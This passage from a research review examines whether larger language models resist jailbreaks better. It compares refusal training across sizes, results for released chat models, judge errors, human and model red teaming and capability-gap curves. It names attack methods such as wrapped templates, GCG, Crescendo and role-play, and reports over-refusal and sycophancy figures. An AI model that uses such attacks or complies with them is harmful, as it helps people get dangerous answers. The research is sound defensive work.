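Even if the trend continues, the point where attack takes more compute than defence has no special meaning. The developer does adversarial training once to protect every input, while the attacker's compute goes towards a single input, which may be all the attacker wants. A developer with a large budget might willingly use a million times as much compute as any one attacker, or might find one successful attack too damaging, however much compute it took.

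The defence compute also excludes the compute needed to build a larger model. In one comparison, Howe and colleagues used only 0.001% of a model's pretraining compute for adversarial training. Building a model ten times as large would take vastly more, although a developer who was going to build the larger model anyway can ignore the difference.

Better methods could help either side. Howe and colleagues note that GCG is a slow way to find training examples, and that newer techniques, which alter a model's internal states instead of its input, might improve the slopes for the defender. But an attacker can switch to an attack that the training didn't cover. Increasing model size in the Pythia series did not protect against attack tokens placed at the beginning of the text, so a forecast based on one attack is likely to be too optimistic.

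Image classifiers offer a precedent. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial attacks on them in 2014, and researchers found that larger networks and more unlabelled data improved robustness. But Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied how robustness changed with training compute, and both concluded that scale alone was not a full solution.

### The same safety training at three sizes

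Adversarial training of classifiers is only a proxy for refusal training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave base models of three sizes the same refusal training and then attacked them. They mainly wanted to measure how much models of the same size differ, but their experiment also tests the effect of size.

The base models came from a public collection described in *DataDecide* (2025), which includes several pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues took three runs at each size and trained each four times on the same examples in different orders, giving twelve models per size. About 13% of the examples in the main training stage concerned safety, including disguised harmful requests.

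They then tested every model on 3,212 harmful requests from published collections, each already wrapped in an attack. They removed requests that overlapped with the training data and sampled 20 replies to each of the rest. A model's vulnerability on a request is the share of its coherent replies that the judge program, WildGuard, didn't label as refusals.

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Mean vulnerability | Range over twelve models | Requests refused every time | Requests never refused |
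|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | about 15 billion | 0.784 | 0.746–0.805 | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| 300M | about 30 billion | 0.703 | 0.635–0.775 | 0.7% | 13.4% |
| 1B | 100 billion | 0.491 | 0.462–0.519 | 11.6% | 8.5% |

Vulnerability falls with size even when measured in log-odds, so the fall isn't an artifact of percentages being compressed near 100%. The log-odds drop by 0.4 from 150M to 300M parameters and by another 0.9 from 300M to 1B, or about 0.4 to 0.5 per doubling. This supports Howe and colleagues' suggestion that larger models learn more from the same safety training.

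### What was the same and what wasn't

Chang and colleagues used the same pretraining data mix, safety examples, training settings, test requests and judge for all three model sizes. But *DataDecide* used 100 pretraining tokens per parameter, so the larger models were also trained on more text. By the standard estimate, the 1B models used about 44 times the pretraining compute of the 150M models. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more parameters from that of more pretraining data.

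*DataDecide* also set the pretraining batch size and learning rate according to model size. The smaller models came from checkpoints about 98% of the way through the planned training. Some of those runs later continued far beyond the plan, so their learning rates at that point may have been different.

The measure of vulnerability also has problems. WildGuard misses many refusals. In a sample of replies from 1B models, it labelled 55% as non-refusals, while human annotators labelled only 30% that way. Chang and colleagues checked the judge only on 1B models, so its error rate on smaller ones is unknown, and Pal found that judges can make more mistakes on small models' replies. Even when a 150M model doesn't refuse, it may be unable to give useful help.

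Lower vulnerability doesn't necessarily mean better judgement either, because a model can achieve it by refusing more requests of every kind. The 1B models refused between 26% and 43% of the harmless requests in a separate set, many of which sounded alarming. The fall in vulnerability would show that larger models are better at recognising disguised harm only if it came without a matching rise in refusals of harmless requests.

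### How much models of one size differ

Vulnerability varied by less than six points among the twelve 1B models. All of them were less vulnerable than every 300M model, so the difference between those two sizes is clear. But the ranges for 150M and 300M overlap, so testing only one model of each size could have led to the conclusion that the 150M model was safer. The twelve 1B models come from only three pretraining runs, so the true variation could be larger than the table shows.

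Chang and colleagues measured this variation more thoroughly in 150 models at 1B, trained on 25 mixes of pretraining data. When one model is used to estimate the average for its data mix, the standard error is 3.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 4.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 10 points or more. If noise is similar at other sizes, one model of each size would be enough to establish the 21-point gap between 300M and 1B, but not the 8-point gap between 150M and 300M. Comparisons of released chat models usually include only one model per size.

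Models differ even more in which attacks work on them than in how often attacks work. When two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training, their vulnerabilities on individual requests had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for models from separate runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, 0.78, for models pretrained on different data. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs from one run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. If an attack works on a small model and fails on a large one, the difference may therefore be due more to the separate training runs than to size.

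If larger models relied less on accidental cues and more on recognising harm itself, separate runs should increasingly fail on the same few hard requests. The correlation between runs changed little despite a large increase in pretraining compute, from 0.78 at 150M to 0.77 at 300M and 0.81 at 1B. This evidence is indirect, because two runs can also agree by learning the same shortcut, and because the small models fail on so many requests that there is less variation to correlate.

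Pretraining data substantially affected the overall rate. At 1B, average vulnerability for the 25 data mixes ranged from 0.46 to 0.66, a spread nearly as wide as the gap between the 300M and 1B models. Without one unusual mix, the highest average is 0.58.

Changing the safety data appeared to have an even larger effect. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples for the 1B models with the same number from other public sources. The new examples contained as many refusals of harmful requests but no refusals of harmless ones. Mean vulnerability fell from 0.49 to 0.25, a bigger drop than from the 300M to the 1B models, although they had expected it to rise.

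The size of this effect is uncertain because the judge makes errors. Of the replies that WildGuard labelled as non-refusals, human annotators agreed on about 76% for models with the new safety data. For the original models, they agreed on 53% across all the data mixes and 75% on this mix, but the 75% comes from only ten replies. Adjusting for these errors would put vulnerability at about 0.19 with the new data and between 0.26 and 0.36 with the old. The choice of safety data still matters at a fixed size, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it matters more than tripling the number of parameters, because nobody has made the same adjustment for the smaller models.

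## Comparisons of released chat models of different sizes

Most evidence about models too large for a university laboratory to train comes from the chat models that companies release. In an influential early comparison, Mazeika and colleagues (2024) ran their public test, HarmBench, on 33 models with 18 attack methods. According to Pal, they found no link between size and robustness among models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in the same family. They argued that training data and procedures mattered more.

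Later comparisons disagree on whether failures become less common, become more common or hardly change as models get larger. Much of the disagreement comes from other things that change along with size, and from differences in what researchers count as a failure.

### What stays mixed with size inside a family

Models in a family usually share an architecture and a way of splitting text into tokens, but not always their pretraining data or safety training. Small models are often made by distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, or by compression, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers also tend to run small models on their own hardware and reach large ones through a company that may add its own settings and filters.

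Comparing models of the same size shows how much some of these factors matter. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 chat models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions, asked both plainly and through 11 kinds of attack. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) gave 21 open models, most of them larger, a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. The table pairs models of equal size from these results.

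| Models compared | Size | Test | Harmful answers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5; a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 7B | Plain requests | 0.2%; 29.7% | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Distilled models with and without safety examples | 1.5B | Average of plain requests and 11 attacks | 1.6%; 28.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| MiniCPM before and after extra training on preferred answers | 2B | Plain requests | 18.6%; 45.7% | Wang and colleagues |
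| Gemma; Gemma 2 | 2B | Published attack templates | 1.1%; 37.7% | Wang and colleagues |

The gap between the two 7B models is about twice the largest gap between sizes within a family on the same test. The comparison is inexact because DeepSeek started from a math version of Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that MiniCPM's extra training rewarded helpfulness without enough safety examples. The conditional version of the case for scale predicts such large differences between models of the same size, but only the 1.5B pair differs mainly in its safety data.

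Compression seems to matter less. The usual method, quantization, stores each parameter in fewer bits. It slightly lowered attack success on Qwen2.5 models in Wang and colleagues' tests. In *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) also found no obvious weakening in quantized versions of the 1.5B model.

### Fewer failures, but a similar effect of wrapping

Pal tested twelve models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each received 400 plain harmful requests and then the same requests wrapped in published attack templates. The table shows the two families that Pal tested at three sizes.

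| Model | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, wrapped | Rise in points | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 1.8 |

Wrapping increased the log-odds of a harmful answer by between 1.7 and 2.9 for all twelve models, whatever their size, which multiplied the odds by between 5.7 and 18.1. Measured in percentage points, though, the effect seems more than five times as large for the smallest Qwen model as for the largest.

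The large models fail less under attack mostly because they already fail less on plain requests. Before wrapping, the log-odds of success were 2.0 lower against Qwen2.5 72B than against the 0.5B model. After wrapping, they were 2.8 lower. About 70% of the gap under attack was therefore present in the plain requests, and for Llama the share was 77%. Wrapped requests succeeded against the 72B model about as often as plain requests did against the 0.5B model, so wrapping cancelled the benefit of being 144 times larger.

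This gives little support to the claim that larger models rely less on surface form. In Pal's results, refusal rates improve greatly with size, but the reduction in the wrapping's effect on refusals is small and uncertain. Panda and Rai found much the same when they reworded requests for seven sizes of Qwen2.5.

Two models show how poorly parameter counts predict failure rates. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion parameters but gave harmful answers to only 25.4% of the wrapped requests, less than half the rate of Llama 3.2 3B. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters and gave harmful answers to 41.0%. That result is less surprising because Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters, about 13 billion, for each token. But DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model and its rate was 12.0%, so the design alone doesn't explain Mixtral's weakness. Mixtral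 was also the oldest model in the test.

Failures also stayed uneven across topics. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the success rate of wrapped requests was 34 percentage points higher for cybercrime than for chemical, biological and similar weapons, a gap equal to 48% of the model's overall rate. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was 11 percentage points, but that was 64% of its overall rate. These figures are rough because each topic had about 80 requests, but they suggest that the larger model was safer overall without refusing more evenly across topics.

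### Which of Pal's results survive the checks?

One person rechecked the judge's labels on about 80 replies from each model. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 for Qwen2.5 72B but 0.71 for the 0.5B model. Across the twelve models, kappa tended to be lower where wrapped requests succeeded more often (correlation −0.96), so the judge was least reliable on the models that looked most vulnerable. Kappa doesn't show whether the errors made those models look better or worse, so Pal tried two corrections.

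The first is for false positives, which are safe replies that the judge labels harmful:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Nobody measured the judge's error rates on Pal's replies, so Pal assumed that it catches 90% of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Correcting for these errors lowers the 72B model's plain failure rate from 1.8% to 0.9% but barely changes the 0.5B model's. The average log-odds shift is still larger for small models than for large ones, but the correction reduces the difference from 0.33 to 0.03. If the false-positive rate were above about 1.8%, the judge's mistakes could account for every plain failure of the best models, and no one could calculate their shifts.

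The group averages show only part of the pattern, because the small group includes the unusually robust Phi-3.5-mini and the large group includes Mixtral. In both the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the corrected shift is about 0.5 larger for the smallest model than for the largest.

The other correction is for replies that neither clearly refuse nor clearly answer. These made up 31.1% of the 0.5B model's replies to wrapped requests and 1.4% of the 72B model's. The judge must have counted some of them as successful attacks, because the 0.5B model's success rate and unclear-reply rate add up to 101.9%. As a stress test, Pal subtracted the full share of unclear replies from each model's success rate. The last column below extends this test to log-odds. It leaves the success rates for plain requests unchanged because Pal didn't count unclear replies to those requests.

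| Model | Wrapped, as reported | Wrapped, unclear replies removed | Log-odds shift, false positives corrected | Log-odds shift, unclear replies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 70.8% | 39.7% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2% | 38.9% | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.6% | 11.2% | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65.6% | 40.9% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8% | 36.4% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.4% | 15.3% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

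Removing unclear replies eliminates the improvement from 0.5B to 7B in Qwen2.5 and reduces the one from 1B to 3B in Llama. The drop to the largest model remains in both families. The small trend in log-odds reverses, so wrapping affects the smallest models least. The safest reading is that wrapping has a large effect at every size and that these data can't show whether the effect shrinks slightly, grows slightly or stays the same as models get larger.

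In the stress test, Phi-3.5-mini's rate falls to 16.2%, which brings it level with Llama 3.1 70B but is still less than half the rate of any other small model. These figures don't support Pal's further conclusion that Phi-3.5-mini's lead over other small models fails under the test.

Pal ran every model below 8B locally with 4-bit quantization and the larger ones through hosted services, so no recalculation can separate the effect of size from that of the serving method. The drop that remains in each family coincides with the switch to hosted services. Quantization results from Wang and colleagues and from Yi and colleagues make compression an unlikely cause, but the hosting companies' filters or different sampling settings could contribute. The large Llama model also comes from a different release. For Qwen2.5, at least, Howe and colleagues found that resistance on their refusal task rose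 steadily from 0.5B to 14B, which independently supports an effect of size.

### When a model is too weak to give a harmful answer

Small models can also look safer than they are. In Yi and colleagues' tests, TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, gave harmful answers to 64% of plain requests, but to only 9% when an attack disguised a key word as a picture made of text characters. Yi and colleagues read the replies and found meaningless phrases unrelated to the request, which the judge had counted as harmless.

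Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in MobiLlama, which gave harmful answers to more than half of the plain questions but to fewer than 10% when the attacker built up to the question over several turns. They also measured how relevant each reply was to the attacker's goal, and found that the model families that seemed to resist complicated attacks best gave the least relevant replies.

Incoherent replies can therefore bias a comparison in either direction. Small models look worse than they are if the judge counts confused replies as harmful, as may have happened in Pal's tests, and better if it counts them as harmless.

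A reply can be correctly labeled harmful and still be less dangerous than the label implies. Among the replies that Wang and colleagues' judge marked harmful, those from the weakest model families were highly repetitive. The repetition rate was about 0.8 for the Dolly family and below 0.05 for the two larger models included for comparison. So a small and a large model with the same attack success rate may give an attacker very different amounts of help.

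Some small models do resist attacks by refusing. Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 630 questions about 76 kinds of crime for *LJ-Bench*. Gemma 2B was the smallest open model they tested and among the most resistant to attacks that use fixed prompts. They examined its replies to see whether it was simply incapable of answering. Depending on the attack, between 62.9% and 92.4% of the replies received the lowest harm score, which they counted as refusals, though some off-topic replies could have received that score too. Stronger evidence that it was capable is that, when attacks succeeded, its answers were structured and about as specific as those of larger models.

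In Wang and colleagues' tests, published jailbreak templates almost never worked on the first-generation Gemma 2B, but several attacks that search for an effective input succeeded more than 40% of the time.

### Families in which larger models do worse

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) provides the clearest case of inverse scaling in a recent model family. It uses newly generated harmful prompts, many based on reports of real incidents involving AI, so that no model could have seen them in training. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of unsafe replies was 6.2% at 1B, 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. Despite the slight drop after 12B, the odds of an unsafe reply were about 2.6 times as high at 27B as at 1B. On an older collection of fixed tests, the 1B and 27B models differed by only 1.1 points.

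The trend differed in other families. The five Qwen3.5 models stayed between 0.9% and 1.4%, and OpenAI's open models improved from 2.9% at 20B to 0.6% at 120B. Gemma 3's percentages imply that it was tested on a different number of prompts per category than the other families, so comparisons between families are less reliable than the trend within Gemma.

Deniz and colleagues read replies to a separate set of harmful prompts and found that the larger Gemma models often gave an ethical warning and then answered in full. In one of their two published examples, the 1B model refused outright and the 27B model complied, which fits a failure of refusal in the larger model. In the other, the 1B model also answered, but gave only general advice that the judge considered safe. It may have lacked the knowledge to give a more harmful answer. On the researchers' factual questions, the 1B model avoided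 errors 46% of the time, compared with 86% for the 27B model. They didn't test how much of the safety trend this difference in knowledge explains.

The larger model also refused less often in general. It refused 0.3% of harmless questions that sounded alarming, while the 1B model refused 3.7%. This general difference could account for some of the larger model's extra harmful answers.

Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar trade-off in Llama. Harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 0.5% in Llama 3.1 8B to 4.4% in Llama 3.3 70B, while refusals of harmless prompts fell from 3.7% to 0.3%. Panda and Rai also found Llama 3.3 70B weaker than Llama 3.1 8B, and it gave the most unsafe replies of the 24 models Deniz and colleagues tested. The 70B model that Pal found more robust was Llama 3.1. Researchers may therefore have reported opposite trends for Llama partly because they tested different 70B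 releases.

### Ability helps with plain requests but not with every attack

Among Wang and colleagues' small models, size was almost unrelated to the average success rate over all tests, with a rank correlation of +0.11. This average combines opposing trends.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were less likely to answer plain harmful questions (correlation −0.71). But under two of the attacks, they were more likely to answer harmful questions. The correlation was +0.54 for Crescendo, which gradually leads a conversation from harmless topics to a harmful one, and +0.55 for SimpleAdaptive, which combines a detailed template with an automatic search. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to be fairly capable to follow the attacker's framing.

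These correlations pool many model families with different safety training. The effect of size is easier to see in a single family tested under one procedure. The table shows how often Qwen3 gave a harmful answer in each test.

| Qwen3 model | Plain requests | SimpleAdaptive | Crescendo | Average of all twelve tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 36% | 41% | 30% | 45% |
| 1.7B | 24% | 60% | 39% | 50% |
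| 4B | 23% | 70% | 39% | 41% |
| 14B | 20% | 96% | 46% | 41% |

The larger models refused more plain requests but complied far more often under SimpleAdaptive, and neither change is visible in the average. With only 70 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but the rise from 41% to 96% is too large to be noise. But AutoDAN, another elaborate attack, which evolves its templates by trial and error, succeeded 49% of the time against the 0.6B model and only 10% of the time against the 14B model.

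Yi and colleagues' smaller survey of 13 small models shows the same split. From Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B, harmful answers to plain requests fell from 7.9% to 0.8%, while average success over five attacks rose from 34.3% to 50.4%. Attack success also rose in Llama 3.2, from 7.4% at 1B to 23.5% at 3B. Yi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that security improves with size, and more clearly so under attack. That conclusion describes their comparison across all families, which includes some very weak small models, but not the attack results within Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.2.

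Pal cites a study of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in which the GCG attack also succeeded more often on larger models, rising from about 33% at 1.5B to 55% at 32B. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two such models and found that the larger gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests, 16% at 32B compared with 30% at 7B.

### Does the family matter more than the size?

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's tendency to refuse or comply depends more on its family than on its size. In their figures, all three sizes of Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to less than 0.2% of requests in the harmful part of OR-Bench, while the rate ranged from 0% to 30% among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers.

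Their statistical test adds little, because it compares three generations of Llama with three of Qwen, all at 7B or 8B, and so doesn't test the effect of size. The difference between families also wasn't significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07 for refusing harmless prompts and 0.14 for harmful answers), and six models are too few to settle whether the families differ. The distilled DeepSeek models complicate the comparison further. They share a developer's name and a training method with DeepSeek but were built from Qwen models, and they behaved much more like each other than like the Qwen models of the same size.

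The choice of judge also affects such comparisons. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models label every reply. The judges agreed almost perfectly about which models refused harmless prompts too often (correlation 0.99), but their estimates of harmful answers had a correlation of only 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark, one judge found harmful answers to 0.11% of prompts and the other to 1.12%. A human check of 50 cases doesn't resolve the disagreement. The paper describes these as cases where the judges disagreed, but reports that the human agreed with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. Those counts add up to more than 50, which is impossible if each case has one correct label.

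A tenfold difference between judges is as large as many reported effects of model size. At such low rates, a ranking of models by how often they give harmful answers may partly reflect how each judge scores replies that begin with a warning and then help a little.

### How opposite trends can both be right

An attack on a chat model succeeds only if the model follows the disguised request, doesn't refuse it and is able to give a harmful answer:

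attack success = share followed × share not refused once followed × share it can answer harmfully

Larger models should be able to follow a larger share of prompts and to answer a larger share harmfully. If safety training works better on larger models, they should also refuse a larger share. The table illustrates possible outcomes with invented numbers.

| Invented model | Followed | Not refused | Able to answer harmfully | Attack success |
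|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 90% | 60% | 22% |
| Medium | 90% | 60% | 90% | 49% |
| Large | 100% | 15% | 100% | 15% |

Refusals improve with each increase in size, but attack success more than doubles from the small to the medium models, then falls by more than two-thirds from the medium to the large ones. A researcher who tests only two adjacent sizes will therefore see only the rise or only the fall. Almost every model understands plain requests, so better refusals show up immediately when those are tested.

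This would explain why Yi and colleagues found that attack success rose with size in Qwen2.5 up to 3B, while Pal found a large fall by 72B. It would also explain why plain requests and elaborate attacks can give opposite trends in the same models. But attack success isn't guaranteed to fall eventually as models grow. Qwen3 14B was capable enough to follow the SimpleAdaptive attack but didn't refuse often enough to stop it.

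Developers' choices can make larger models either more or less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if they understand those requests no better than smaller models do. A company that wants its largest model to refuse fewer harmless questions may accept more harmful answers, which would fit the Gemma 3 results and the comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B. Another company may give its largest model the most safety training, which could produce the opposite trend. Neither trend would then be a general effect of size.

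HarmBench's null result is harder to reconcile with Pal's. The difference is more likely to come from the attacks, the models or how the models were served than from HarmBench having few very small models, which Pal suggests is part of the reason. In Pal's own data, the largest and most reliable fall in Qwen2.5 is between 7B and 72B, almost exactly the range HarmBench covered. HarmBench included attacks that search for a weakness in each model, and it used the same sampling rule throughout. Pal used fixed templates that had been public for some time, and developers could have trained their newer models to refuse them. A large model might then refuse a familiar template but still comply when an attacker adapts.

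## Attacks by people and by models of graded ability

People change their approach when a model refuses, as do language models that researchers set up as attackers, while published attack templates stay the same. A model's resistance to attackers that adapt may depend on whether it is more capable than they are, as well as on how capable it is. If so, a model that is hard to attack at release could be easy to attack a year later, once better attackers exist.

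### Human testers against three sizes of model

An early experiment with human attackers came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 US crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and get it to say harmful things. Researchers call this kind of testing red teaming. The assistant ran on models with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four kinds:

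- The plain model had only one example conversation in its prompt to show it how to act as an assistant.
- The prompted model had 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- With rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 replies, a separate scoring model ranked them, and the tester saw only the two least harmful.
- With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further training adjusted the prompted model itself so that its replies scored well with the same scoring model.

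At each turn, testers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues used the choices from attacks on the 52B prompted model to train a scoring model of each size, which is why 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks went to that model. The other eleven combinations of size and kind received between 1,151 and 3,081 attacks each. The researchers assigned testers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they were attacking.

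Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. The other three kinds showed no trend with size, although the models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall. The results for the plain and RLHF models resemble those of the later controlled experiments, in which size helped most reliably when models had also received safety training.

### A trend in one measure and not in the other

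The RLHF trend comes from an automatic measure, the lowest harmlessness score that the scoring model gave to any of the assistant's replies in a conversation. Ganguli and colleagues also asked the testers to rate their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model.

RLHF trains a model to maximise the automatic score, which is a good reason to distrust that score here. A larger model might only be better at writing replies that score well. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they expected the RLHF models to do well on the score because of this training. They also paired each RLHF model with a scoring model of its own size, so the 52B model may have improved because it had better feedback.

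The testers' ratings have a different weakness, because people disagree about what counts as success. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement among them and the original tester had a kappa of only 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 on a simple yes or no. The ratings still clearly showed that rejection sampling made attacks harder, so they would probably also have shown an equally large effect of model size.

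Howe and colleagues add that three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The crowdworkers' attempts also did not cover every type of attack. Anthropic staff found that the RLHF model would produce harmful text when asked to play a malevolent character, but the released data contains no attacks of this kind.

So the experiment is weaker evidence that scale helps than its main result suggests. It also varied only the target models. The testers were the same people throughout, and all three sizes of model were much less able than they were by any general standard. To see what happens when a target catches up with its attacker, researchers need attackers whose ability they can vary.

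### Putting attackers and targets on one scale

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) had language models try to talk target models into giving harmful answers, much as a human tester would. The first version of the study covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The 2026 revision covers more than 600, with 29 targets.

More capable models were better attackers, and success fell as the target's ability rose relative to the attacker's. The researchers summarise both trends in a single curve. Its input is the capability gap, which they define with benchmark scores between 0 and 1:

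gap = log-odds of the attacker's score − log-odds of the target's score

log-odds of attack success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The curve fits well, with the gap accounting for 83% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.83). Each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

A score of 0.898, roughly the level of a human expert, has log-odds of 2.18. The table shows what the curve predicts for an attacker with that score against four targets.

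| Target's score | Log-odds of target's score | Gap | Log-odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.44 | −0.03 | 49% |
| 0.898 | 2.18 | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | −0.77 | −2.12 | 11% |
| 0.97 | 3.48 | −1.30 | −3.04 | 5% |

The curve for attack success has no turning point where target and attacker are equally able, although Panfilov and colleagues say that success drops sharply once the target is more able. The curve is a straight line in log-odds, and in percentage points it is steepest at 50% success, where the attacker is still ahead by 0.46. Success falls by 19 points from there to equal ability, and by another 14 over the same distance beyond it. A developer therefore gains something from every improvement in the target relative to the attacker.

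In the last two rows of the table, the predicted success rate halves when the target's benchmark score rises from 0.95 to 0.97. Benchmarks contain mistakes, and near the top of the scale even small ones cause large errors in the forecast. If 2% of a test's official answers are wrong, for example, a perfect model will score about 0.98.

### Ability or safety training?

On the curve, a gain for the attacker counts the same as a loss for the target, but the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

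When only the attacker changes, the target's safety training stays the same, so any rise in success must come from the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues' finding that more capable models are better attackers is well supported because they made this comparison with about twenty attackers for each target.

Target models differ in much more than ability. A model with a higher benchmark score is usually newer, and its developer has usually had more time and more reason to work on safety training. The benchmark score may therefore predict resistance because it reflects differences in safety training. Using 600 pairs doesn't help with this problem, because they include only 29 targets, and models from the same developer tend to share training methods.

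Four early Llama models do not fit the curve. This would be expected if safety training matters separately from ability, because a curve based only on benchmark scores does not account for it. Llama's safety training seems to have changed a lot between generations, since Llama 2 refused far more harmless prompts than Llama 3.3.

Some of the fall in attack success could still be a real effect of ability, since Chang and colleagues' larger models resisted attacks better after the same refusal training. But Wang and colleagues found that two elaborate attacks succeeded more often against the more capable of their small models, which a straight line in log-odds can't represent.

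Skill at attacking other models is also narrower than general ability. Attack success correlated with high scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, plausibly because attacking a chat model is largely a matter of persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. If persuasion is the relevant skill, two attackers with the same overall score could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

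### Will human attackers stop succeeding?

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that attackers whose ability stays fixed, such as people, may become ineffective against future models. On their curve, a human expert who succeeds half the time against today's target would succeed one time in nine against a target with an ability score of 0.95. A developer might conclude that better models will eventually make human red teaming pointless and most human attackers harmless.

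The forecast holds only if people's ability is fixed, which is doubtful for several reasons. The simplest is that people can use models. Someone who lets a model write the attack is at least as able as that model, so the relevant gap is between the target and the best model available to the attacker. If the attacker and the target both rise from 0.898 to 0.95, the curve predicts that success will stay at 31%.

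By contrast, a system already in use is predicted to become easier to attack as attackers improve. A target at 0.85 stays there unless the developer updates it. As the best available attacker goes from 0.85 to 0.898 and then to 0.95, the predicted success of attacks on that target rises from 31% to 49% to 79%. This applies most clearly to models whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

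People also differ in ways that an exam score doesn't capture. Ganguli and colleagues estimated how effective each crowdworker was and found that some were particularly good at drawing out harmful replies. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers made 80% of the attacks. A score of 0.898 measures how well experts answer test questions, and it may be a poor guide to what the most gifted or persistent attackers can do, and those are the attackers a developer has to worry about.

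The direction of the forecast is still plausible, because an attacker who doesn't improve should find better-defended models harder to break. Measuring how quickly that happens would require tests with real people and current systems.

### Why an earlier comparison found the opposite

In a survey of many models, Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be less resistant to attack, with correlations of −28% to −43% between general ability and resistance.

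The trend is weak by their own standard, which counts correlations below 40% as low. With 26 models, a rank correlation weaker than about 39% isn't statistically significant at the usual level either.

A survey like this can mislead, because a sample with an able but permissive model at one end and a weak but cautious model at the other will tend to suggest that ability makes models easier to attack. Mixtral 8x22B had an ability score near the top, at 4.85, just ahead of Llama 3 70B at 4.58, and Llama 2 7B scored −1.86. In other tests, models from Mistral, the company that makes Mixtral, complied with harmful requests fairly readily, while Llama 2 refused many harmless ones.

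In a later sample, the most capable models might come from companies that invest heavily in safety training. The correlation could then change sign even if ability had no effect of its own. Ren and colleagues and Panfilov and colleagues may therefore disagree mostly because they tested different sets of models, although their attacks also differed.

Another of Ren and colleagues' results is more useful for the case for scale, because it contrasts different tests within one group of models. Scores on ETHICS, a test of whether a model recognises ordinary moral considerations, had a correlation of 82% with ability. Two tests of how models behave had negative correlations with ability, −50% for a measure of ethical conduct in text-based games and −67% for avoiding sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The correlations with compute were similar, at 82%, −32% and −67%.

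More capable models thus showed more knowledge of right and wrong but did not behave better. Ren and colleagues caution against relying on the distinction between knowledge and behaviour without testing it, and three benchmarks are a small sample. But the gap matches the finding by Klerings and colleagues that models can internally recognise harmful requests and still answer them.

### A public competition against AI agents

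Surveys and model attackers leave out what developers fear most, which is large numbers of motivated people attacking the systems that companies sell. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition to attack such systems with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from eight developers, for prizes worth $171,800.

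The targets were agents, which are models that can use tools such as a shop's ordering system or a database of medical records. In each of 44 scenarios, a participant won by making the agent break the policy it had been given in a specified way. An automated judge decided whether an attack had succeeded, and participants could appeal to human experts.

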